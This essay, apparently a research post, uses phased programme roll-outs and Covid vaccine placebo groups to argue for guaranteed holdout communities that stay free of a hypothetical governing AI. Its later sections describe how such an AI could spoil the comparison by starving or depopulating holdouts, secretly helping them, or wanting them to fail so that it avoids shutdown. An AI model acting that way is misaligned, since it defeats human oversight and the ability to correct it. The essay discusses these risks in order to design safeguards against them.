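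Phased entry can also, in principle, reveal a long-term effect through a series of short gaps. Write e(t) for the effect of t years in the programme. After a year and a half, the late villages are still untreated, so the gap between the groups is e(1.5). After three years, the late villages have had a year and a half themselves, and the gap is e(3) − e(1.5). Adding up the gaps every eighteen months gives the effect of ten and a half years:

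e(10.5) = e(1.5) + [e(3) − e(1.5)] + … + [e(10.5) − e(9)]

The policy in communities A and D raised a score by 2 points for ten years and then lowered it by 4. If villages had adopted that policy eighteen months apart, the first gap would be 2, the next five 0 and the seventh −6. The gaps add up to −4, the correct long-term effect.

This again assumes that the effect depends only on the length of exposure. Researchers must also measure the gap at the right time. If Progresa had caused a harm after ten years, early and late villages would have differed only from spring 2008 to the end of 2009. Researchers returned to these families in 2007 and 2017, so they would have seen no harm the first time and equal harm in both groups the second. Adding the gaps together also adds to the error. If the seven gaps have independent random errors of the same size, the error in their sum is about 2.6 times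 as large as the error in one. Any lasting difference between the two groups that is unrelated to the programme is counted seven times.

In 2003 researchers also added a new comparison group of 151 villages that had not yet joined, which let them compare five and a half years in the programme with none. But they had to choose these villages by matching rather than at random, and the programme took them in the following year. Parker and Vogl used the national roll-out instead, comparing people who benefited as children with people who had been slightly too old to benefit. They explain that following an experiment for decades is expensive and difficult, especially when many people migrate.

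A programme in Nicaragua that began in 2000 gave two randomly chosen groups three years of payments each, at different times (3ie 2019). Because both groups eventually received the same amount, comparing them later shows whether the age at which children benefited matters, but not what the programme did overall. Honduras randomised a similar programme across 70 municipalities and, during the five years it ran, never extended it to poor families in the control municipalities. Researchers can therefore still compare five years of payments with none.

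### Vaccine volunteers on a placebo

Volunteers in the large trials of Covid-19 vaccines knew they had an even chance of receiving a placebo, usually an injection of salt water. About 22,000 people in Pfizer's trial received the placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The Pfizer and Moderna trials began in summer 2020, and by the end of the year both vaccines had proved highly effective in the short term.

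The companies then offered the vaccine to people on the placebo. As many as two-thirds of Moderna's volunteers were at high risk from the virus. Researchers quoted in GBH News' *Study volunteers get a key question answered* (2021) thought it was right to tell volunteers what they had received, because the vaccine was 95% effective against a dangerous disease. Peres (2021) reports in *Vaccine trial participants who received placebo now hop the line* that some of Pfizer's volunteers had campaigned for the vaccine on social media. Pfizer told them that anyone who wanted a first dose could have one by 1 March.

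*Long-Term Studies Of COVID-19 Vaccines Hurt By Placebo Recipients Getting Immunized* (Michigan Public, 2021) reports that by February many people in the placebo groups had accepted vaccination. Researchers could no longer make a long-term randomised comparison of how well protection lasted or whether late side effects appeared. Other companies' trials also lost participants. *Unblinding Plans For COVID-19 Vaccine Trials Take Roads Less Travelled* (Pink Sheet) reports that more than 5% of participants in Johnson & Johnson's trial asked which injection they had received because they were now eligible for an authorised vaccine.

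The loss of the placebo groups also helped people who wanted to discredit the vaccines. Science-Based Medicine criticises Joseph Mercola, an opponent of vaccination, for claiming that the companies had sabotaged their trials and that nobody would ever know whether the vaccines were safe. He was exaggerating, since the trials had produced months of randomised data and people outside them got vaccinated at different times. But without a placebo group, such a claim is harder to answer when it concerns effects that appear after several years.

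In December 2020 the Pulitzer Center described three proposals for the placebo groups in Covid-19 vaccine trials. Pfizer wanted to tell volunteers what they had received once health authorities gave priority to people like them, and to vaccinate those who had received the placebo. Lindsey Baden, one of the leaders of Moderna's trial, wanted to offer the vaccine to everyone in the placebo group immediately. Steven Goodman, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, preferred a blinded crossover, in which everyone would get a second pair of injections containing whichever of the vaccine or placebo they had not yet received. Everyone would be vaccinated, but nobody would know who had been vaccinated first.

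Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group. In the first six months, 100 people on the placebo and 5 vaccinated people fall ill, so the vaccine prevents 95% of cases. The groups then cross over. In the next six months, 5 of the newly vaccinated fall ill, compared with 20 of those vaccinated at the start. If a fresh vaccine still prevents 95% of cases, 5 cases among the newly vaccinated correspond to about 100 in an unvaccinated group. The early group had 20 cases instead of 100, so its protection has faded to 80%.

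Keeping the order secret matters because people who know they are protected may take more risks. If the early group knew it was fully vaccinated while the others were still waiting for a second dose, its members might go out more and catch the virus more often, which would look like fading protection.

A blinded crossover still gives less reliable results than a lasting placebo group, and it assumes that the vaccine works the same way for people vaccinated six months later. It could reveal a harm that appears after ten years, but the early group would show it only six months before the others. Adding up gaps, as in the Mexican villages, would take twenty steps to cover ten years, and the random error would be about 4.5 times that of a single gap.

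### Reasons for withholding a benefit

The less people lose by going untreated, the easier it is to justify keeping them untreated for a long time. Countries can leave Antarctic valleys alone indefinitely because nobody lives there, but volunteers in vaccine trials risked serious illness for as long as they stayed on the placebo.

Doctors usually justify a placebo by real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. This justification is weak when a benefit is already visible and the harm is only possible. Suppose a village gains 2 points a year from a policy, with a 5% chance that after ten years it loses 4 points a year instead. Over thirty years, the village gains 60 points if there is no harm. If there is harm and nobody discovers the cause, it gains 20 points and then loses 80, a net loss of 60. The average gain is 54 points. Experts would be evenly balanced between adopting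 and refusing the policy only if the chance of harm were 50%.

Holding out can still be worthwhile for everyone else. If five of a hundred such villages never adopt the policy and the harm appears, comparison with the five shows its cause at once, and the other 95 drop the policy and avoid any further loss. The five villages give up an average of 54 points each, or 270 in all. The other 95 each have a 5% chance of avoiding a loss of 80 points, which is worth 380 points in all. The hundred villages together gain 110 points on average, but the five that hold out are worse off.

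Compensation could correct that. If each of the 95 villages gave up about 2.8 points, the five would lose nothing on average, and the 95 would still come out ahead. But if holdouts receive money for better food and schools, their children may do well because of the money rather than because they avoided the policy. Researchers could solve this by paying a small group of adopters the same amount and comparing the holdouts with them. The extra payments would make the study more expensive, and this example has only 110 points to spare.

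Consent is a strong justification in a trial that lasts a few months. Medical Xpress (2020) reports an argument that vaccine volunteers had no absolute right to jump the queue, because they knew the study was for the benefit of society. An adult can hardly give equally informed consent to going without a benefit for thirty years when nobody yet knows how large it is. Volunteers must also be free to withdraw. If 5% of those remaining left each year, only 36% of the original group would be left after twenty years, and they would probably differ from those who had withdrawn. Children are a harder case, because a parent can consent for a 4-year-old who may disagree at 16, after missing twelve years of the benefit.

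Scarcity avoids much of this difficulty because some people have to wait anyway. Goodman suggested telling volunteers that they had received the placebo as soon as people of their age and risk became eligible for the vaccine. Nobody in the trial would then wait longer than similar people outside it. But vaccine shortages often end long before a slow harm appears. A legislature can apply a new law to everyone on the same day, so scarcity is no reason to leave anyone out.

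With phased entry, a government can promise that everybody will get the programme. An eighteen-month wait may be tolerable, especially if the government could not enrol every village at once. But if a harm takes ten years to appear, keeping an untreated group until then means making some villages wait more than ten years. A child who is 8 at the start would be too old for a programme meant for schoolchildren by the time their village joined. With shorter delays, researchers have to rely on adding up gaps.

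A lottery addresses a different objection, that officials will make the poorest or least influential people wait. If everyone has the same chance, nobody can complain of being singled out, and researchers get groups that are alike at the start. People accept this more easily before the draw than ten years later, when the losers can see how well the winners have done. Drawing new lots every year would share the burden more evenly but destroy the long-term comparison. Even if half the villages went without the policy each year, only about one in a thousand would go without it for ten years in a row.

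Combining consent with a lottery solves more of these problems than either does alone. Some people doubt a new policy from the beginning and think they would lose little by going without it. A government could recruit twice as many villages willing to go without the policy as it needs, then draw lots to decide which of them do. Both halves would have volunteered, so comparing them would avoid selection bias. However, doubters may respond to the policy differently from enthusiasts, and every village would have to agree in advance to adopt it if the draw went that way.

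## Guaranteed holdout communities under a governing AI

The governments and drug companies that kept these untreated groups were separate from the policy or vaccine they were testing. A governing AI, meaning a hypothetical AI system entrusted with running a civilization or a large part of it, could itself choose the untreated group and decide which outcomes are recorded. It might advise the officials who select the holdouts, collect most of the statistics and help people interpret them. If its values were slightly wrong, the communities it governed might have no independent way of finding out.

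Suppose people ask the AI to raise a welfare score that combines health, income and reported satisfaction. The score leaves out how well people can settle disputes and care for one another without the AI's help. In every community that follows the AI's guidance, the score goes up by 2 points and stays there. Meanwhile the missing ability declines, and each year's decline costs people 0.2 points of welfare. After t years, the AI's true effect is:

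true effect = 2 − 0.2t

For the first ten years, the community is better off. By year 30, its people are 4 points worse off than they would have been, but the official score still shows a gain of 2. Long before then, other communities will probably have adopted the AI's guidance or lost many residents to places that did.

Even with a holdout, researchers would miss this error if they compared only official scores, because the gap would still be 2 points in the AI's favour. To find it, they would also have to measure the missing ability in both places.

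### Proposals for keeping communities different

A brief search found no detailed proposal to guarantee untreated communities under a governing AI. The closest explicit suggestion is a reader's comment on a forum post, *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction*. The commenter thinks a very capable AI should keep several clusters of people with different degrees of autonomy, partly as "parallel experiments in long-term stability" and partly as backups for one another. Other writers have discussed related questions, but their ideas apply to holdouts only by inference.

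In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on an "archipelago" of communities adds a central government that stops them from attacking one another and protects the right to leave. Both schemes protect a community from force, but its members can still choose to leave until few remain. If families leave community D because children in A are healthier, either scheme is working as intended, and D may be nearly empty by the time the harm appears.

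William MacAskill, another philosopher, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity should keep its options open instead of settling on one set of values, so he favours cultural diversity and political experiments. He also treats migration as some evidence that the society people move to is better. In the example above, that evidence would be misleading after year 10, when people would still be moving towards the higher official score.

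The economist Robin Hanson worries about cultural drift, in which nothing weeds out harmful changes to a culture. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he says the health of cultural evolution depends on selection pressure, variety, and how fast the environment and cultures change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, another writer's summary of his views, reports his forecast that innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years. The descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take centuries to build a new civilization. These holdouts would replace the rest of the population, which would learn nothing from them.

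In October 2026, Hanson wrote that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find less destructive ways for cultures to improve than mass death and fragmentation. A comparison group is one candidate, because people can abandon a harmful practice after seeing others do better without it.

*Pay Pariah Cults?* proposes something close to subsidising holdouts. Society would pay people to create and join cultures that differ from the dominant one and are insular enough to stay different, with higher payments for unusual positions on war, democracy or death than for unusual food or clothes. This would increase variety but produce poor comparison groups. If a community rejected the AI, elections and modern medicine together, nobody could tell which rejection had made its people better or worse off. A holdout kept for comparison should be as ordinary as possible apart from doing without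 the AI.

The proposal also shows why a guarantee needs limits. Hanson writes that under such a scheme Vladimir Putin would be a hero if he were founding a lasting culture of aggression, and he admits that most people see the norms at stake as settled moral truths. A guarantee can protect a community's choice to live without the AI while still forbidding the community to attack its neighbours or abuse its own members.

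Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, favours many AI stewards over a single governing AI. Each would serve one community and follow rules that the community wrote. Researchers could then compare communities with different stewards. But if most stewards ran on the same underlying model, they might share an error that such comparisons could not reveal.

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang describes Polis, a program for public debate in which people can only agree or disagree with one another's statements. It highlights statements that people on both sides accept. In one dispute, it produced principles within three weeks, and these later became law. A tool this good at finding a policy for everyone could also remove holdouts quickly. But it also groups people who feel similarly, so a government could use it to find those who still have doubts about the AI and ask whether they would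 like to live without it.

Holdouts also need protection from stronger rivals. SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) records Tang and plex agreeing that a community can govern itself well and still lose to one that puts all its resources into industry and conquest. As a remedy, they discuss keeping communities that favour defence at the forefront of technology. A holdout would find that difficult because it has given up the AI that its rivals use to develop their technology, so somebody else would have to defend it.

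The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* criticises both the AI companies and their opponents for wanting one approach for everybody. It quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". If everyone merged with machines, no untreated people would remain. Some of the companies' opponents want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would leave no treated people, so nobody could learn what benefits the AI would have brought.

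### Checks inside the AI

An error in a governing AI's values could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a future in which AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It argues that people could then build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Digital error correction would preserve the values, and an institution with no serious rivals could carry out enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a competitor or settling in space beyond its control. The paper leaves largely open whether people would want such institutions.

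The same technology could preserve a guarantee for holdouts. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making and a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals such an institution could maintain. People could add a rule that some communities must always be free of the AI's guidance.

Having the AI check itself might seem easier than maintaining holdout communities. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution facing a difficult decision could start fresh copies of an AI system with its original values, give them different information, and have them discuss what to do. It could also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each of five systems independently made the wrong decision 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

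These checks prevent values from drifting, but they can't correct an error that was there from the start. In the welfare score example, a fresh copy would confirm that the AI should raise the score, because that was its original goal. Agreement among five copies would be no better evidence than the opinion of one, since the copies differ only in the information they have received. Holdouts could expose the error because their residents live differently.

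### How many holdouts are enough

The number of holdouts needed depends on the size of the harm relative to the ordinary differences between communities. Let d be the harm divided by the standard deviation of community averages. If there are enough treated communities to estimate their average almost exactly, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the n holdouts, and the standard error of the gap between the treated and holdout averages is about 1/√n, in the same units as d.

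To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true harm must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8/√n gives:

n = (2.8/d)²

A harm of one standard deviation therefore requires 8 holdouts, and a harm of half a standard deviation requires 32. These numbers rise if conditions are less favourable:

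| Conditions | Holdouts for d = 1 | Holdouts for d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, holdouts entirely free of the AI | 8 | 32 |
| Twenty outcomes tested together | 15 | 60 |
| Holdouts exposed to a fifth of the AI's influence | 13 | 49 |
| Holdouts exposed to half of the AI's influence | 32 | 126 |

Researchers who test twenty outcomes at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the AI does no harm. The second row of the table therefore uses a threshold of 0.25% for each outcome.

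The formula also assumes a large civilization. If there were only fifty communities in all, researchers would need ten holdouts to detect a harm of one standard deviation, because the average of the other forty would be uncertain too. Fifty communities would be too few to reliably detect a harm of half a standard deviation, however researchers divided them. That would take at least 126, half of them holdouts.

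The number of holdouts does not grow with the population, so they make up a small share of a large civilization. Sixty holdouts of 1,000 people each would be about one in 130,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If everyone else together paid each resident twice the average income every year, it would cost them about 0.0015% of their income. The money would not make up for everything the residents miss, but such a civilization could not plausibly claim that it can't afford a comparison group.

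### Size and likeness

For statistical purposes, many small communities are better than a few large ones. Suppose individual health scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the underlying differences between communities have a standard deviation of 3. To detect a harm of 3 points, researchers would need 16 holdouts of 25 people (400 in total), 10 of 100 people (1,000) or 9 of 1,000 people (9,000). Adding residents to a community does not reduce the uncertainty from differences between communities, which is most of the uncertainty in the larger ones.

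Communities of about 100 people can survive for generations. In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, Hanson notes that Amish-like groups consist of autonomous units of roughly that size and are wary of density and of easy travel and communication. But 100 people can't run a hospital or train surgeons. If all the holdouts shared one hospital, they would no longer be independent, since one incompetent surgeon could make every holdout look unhealthy. Several separate networks, each with its own hospital and teacher training, would be a reasonable compromise, though they would need more people than the statistics alone require.

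The holdouts must also resemble the communities they are compared with. The Amish already watch how new technology affects their neighbours before deciding whether to adopt it. UnHerd quotes the researcher Jameson Wetmore as saying, "The Amish use us as an experiment." They could learn a great deal from a governing AI's effects on other people, but others could learn less by comparing themselves with the Amish, whose religion, schooling and work were already different.

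Volunteers for life without an AI would probably be unusual too. They might be more religious, more suspicious of authority or better at practical work. Even with a lottery among willing communities, the comparison would understate the average harm if enthusiasts relied on the AI more and were harmed more as a result. Researchers could use records of every community from before the AI to measure how much the volunteers differed from everyone else, but not how differently the volunteers would have responded to it.

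### Independence from the AI's advice

A holdout can refuse the AI's guidance and still be influenced by it through imported medicines, textbooks, films and prices. If holdouts get a fifth of the exposure that other communities get, and the harm is proportional to exposure, comparing the two groups shows only four-fifths of the harm. Detecting it then takes about one and a half times as many communities as it would if the holdouts were unexposed. If they get half the exposure, it takes four times as many. No number of holdouts would reveal a harm that reached everyone equally, as lead from petrol nearly did.

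Holdouts could reduce their exposure by training their own teachers and doctors and keeping their own power supplies and archives. AI would make it easier to shut out the rest of the world, for example by filtering what residents read or writing books that suit their beliefs. But a community that relied on AI for this would be treated, even if nobody in it asked an AI for advice.

Complete independence would be cruel in some cases. If the AI discovered a cure for a childhood cancer, few people would accept that children in holdouts must die to keep the comparison clean. The holdouts could accept treatments for life-threatening illness, and researchers could record each one. If such treatments made up a fifth of the AI's influence, the number of holdouts needed to detect a harm of half a standard deviation would rise from 32 to 49. Keeping seventeen more communities would be better than withholding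 the cure.

Children would still miss other benefits because of their parents' choice. They would have to learn what life was like elsewhere and be free to leave as adults, even though departures would shrink the comparison group.

### Lasting longer than the lag

A holdout that loses 3% of its residents a year through net emigration keeps 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of them after thirty years. Newcomers could restore its numbers, but they would already have been exposed to the AI. Births would replace residents better, and a community where births exceeded deaths by about 3% a year could keep its size. It would still lose people selectively, because those who most wanted the AI's guidance would leave.

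Researchers could avoid this selection by following all the original residents, including those who had moved. But the 60% who left would have been exposed to the AI. If they suffered the full harm, the measured gap would be 40% as large, and detecting it would take about six times as many holdout communities (196 instead of 32 for a harm of half a standard deviation). Keeping residents through good schools and reliable jobs would probably cost less than following so many extra communities.

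Whole communities can drop out too, by collapsing or voting to adopt the AI's guidance. If each holdout had a 2% chance of dropping out every year, 55% would remain after thirty years. A government that needed 32 communities at the end would have to start with 59 to expect that many, and with roughly 70 to be about 95% sure. At 5% a year, it would have to start with 150 to expect 32.

Nobody knows in advance how long the slowest harm will take to appear. A thirty-year guarantee would cover a harm that appears when the first children raised under the AI become parents, but not one that appears in their grandchildren. The AI would also change over time. If its developers replaced it in year 20 with a version that had different values, harm from the new version might not appear until long after year 30. The guarantee would have to restart after each major change to the AI, or have no end date,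 like the protected areas in Antarctica.

Holdouts that never followed any version of the AI would serve as a comparison group for every version. However, if harm appeared in year 40, comparison with these holdouts alone would not show which version had caused it. Keeping a separate group of communities on each old version would help, but it would require more communities and continued maintenance of software that might be faulty.

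### Measurements and the power to stop

The AI should not choose the outcomes by which people judge it. Before it took office, people could agree on a list of outcomes that included some it was not trying to improve, such as how well residents cope during a week without it. Holdout communities could add to the list later, since they might notice changes in their relatives who live under the AI that nobody had thought to measure. Keeping raw records and blood samples would let researchers look for harms nobody had foreseen.

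Hanson suggests a related commitment in *Four Culture Fixes*, to measure the actual long-term influence of today's groups through their descendants and culture. This would make it harder for people to redefine success after seeing the results. But influence is the wrong measure for detecting an AI with faulty values, because a culture can spread widely even if its members are worse off.

Measuring so many things could require intrusive surveillance. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discuss limiting this in weapons monitoring by using a decentralised network of automated agents, which would keep the information confidential and show it to humans only if it met clear criteria that people had agreed beforehand. Communities could use a similar system. For example, the network might report to a human court only after treated communities had done worse than holdouts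 on an agreed outcome for three years in a row.

The court would need the power to stop the AI from issuing new guidance, and people would need to know how to manage without it. A small group of holdouts could not teach everyone at once. If 1% of the world's teachers knew the older methods, and each teacher who knew them trained one more a year, training the rest would take about seven years. Communities might therefore have to phase out the AI, starting with the decisions that people could most easily take over.

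### If the AI undermines the guarantee

A governing AI could spoil the comparison without attacking the holdouts, by giving them poor land, recruiting their best doctors or persuading residents to leave with truthful accounts of the benefits of life elsewhere. If people judged the AI by the gap between treated and untreated communities, it could widen that gap by harming the untreated ones instead of helping the treated ones. The AI's goal should therefore never include the holdouts' results. Even then, an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have a reason to want the holdouts to fail.

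A governing AI might also distort the comparison out of kindness. If it cared about everybody's health, it might see no reason to leave out the children in holdouts and might secretly help them. The two groups would then look more alike, and the comparison would understate the AI's harms or benefits.

Dividing power would make interference harder. Peterson and her co-authors propose a defence against dangerous technology in which watchers monitor one another and act together against any that malfunction. Separate organisations with different AI systems could guard the holdouts in a similar way. But like Tang's stewards, those systems might share an error if developers had trained them alike. The holdouts would therefore also need human guards and inspectors who did not rely on AI.

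None of this would stop a much more powerful AI determined to remove the holdouts. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right that a dominant institution could easily suppress opposition, a legal guarantee would give them little protection. Holdouts could help against an AI that mostly kept its promises but was wrong about something important. Such an AI could govern well enough for people to leave it in charge for decades.

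### Errors that nobody can measure

Suppose the AI gradually teaches people to value comfort more than independence. After thirty years they report that they are happier than people in the holdouts, and by their new standards they are right. If we judged the AI by comparing satisfaction scores, we would count the change in values as a success.

People in the treated and holdout communities could judge each other's way of life. If each group preferred its own, that would show that their values had diverged, though not which group was right. Similarly, *AGI and Lock-in* treats it as a warning sign when an AI endorses an option that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. Communities could then debate whether they wanted the change while some people still remembered the alternative.

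Even then, comparing the communities wouldn't reveal harm to anyone outside all of them unless people thought to look for it. For example, the AI might mistreat animals or digital minds that people in both groups ignored, or use up resources that later generations would need.

### Substitutes for permanent holdouts

Having communities take turns without the AI would spread the burden and help people keep the skills to govern themselves. But a year without the AI would not turn a community that had followed it for twenty years into an untreated comparison group.

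Introducing the AI in stages would give later communities some warning before their own decline began. But if a harm takes thirty years to appear, the last communities would have to wait more than thirty years to serve as an untreated group, so they would be holdouts in practice.

Reversible trials would give the AI authority for a fixed period and end it unless people voted to renew, so a majority would not have to act to stop it. But voters in the welfare example would see the official score 2 points higher at every renewal. Switching the AI off for a while would not settle whether it had helped either, since people might do worse only because they had forgotten how to live without it.

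Simulation could in principle shorten the wait for delayed harms to appear. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considers computer simulations of people detailed enough to think and act as the originals would, and suggests that copying them would allow much better experiments in social science. Researchers could put two copies of the same community under different governments. If the simulations ran at a hundred times normal speed, thirty years would take less than four months, and people could see the harm before any real community adopted the policy that caused it.

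Copying would also remove selection, since both groups would start with the same people. If the outcomes of the two copies had a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed would be:

pairs = 2(1 − r) × (2.8/d)²

With a correlation of 0.9, seven pairs would be enough to detect a harm of half a standard deviation. The correlation would probably fall over the years as small accidents made the copies diverge. With no correlation, researchers would need 63 pairs.

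Simulated holdouts would work only if the simulation captured whatever caused the harm. A simulation from the 1920s that treated lead as harmless at low doses would have predicted no harm from leaded petrol. If the governing AI built the simulation, any mistake the AI made about what matters to people could affect both the policy and the test. Real holdouts would still be useful for checking the simulation's predictions.

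Digital people might also have experiences and interests, in which case running a thousand copies of a community under a harmful government could hurt far more people than keeping a few dozen communities without the AI. Simpler models would avoid this harm but would be less likely to predict slow changes in how people live and what they value.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing emulations of human minds and asking them about future choices. Like the archived blood that researchers use to study PFAS, a mind stored before the AI began governing could help people see how they had changed. But it could not show them how to run a school or a clinic without the AI in a world that had changed since it was stored.
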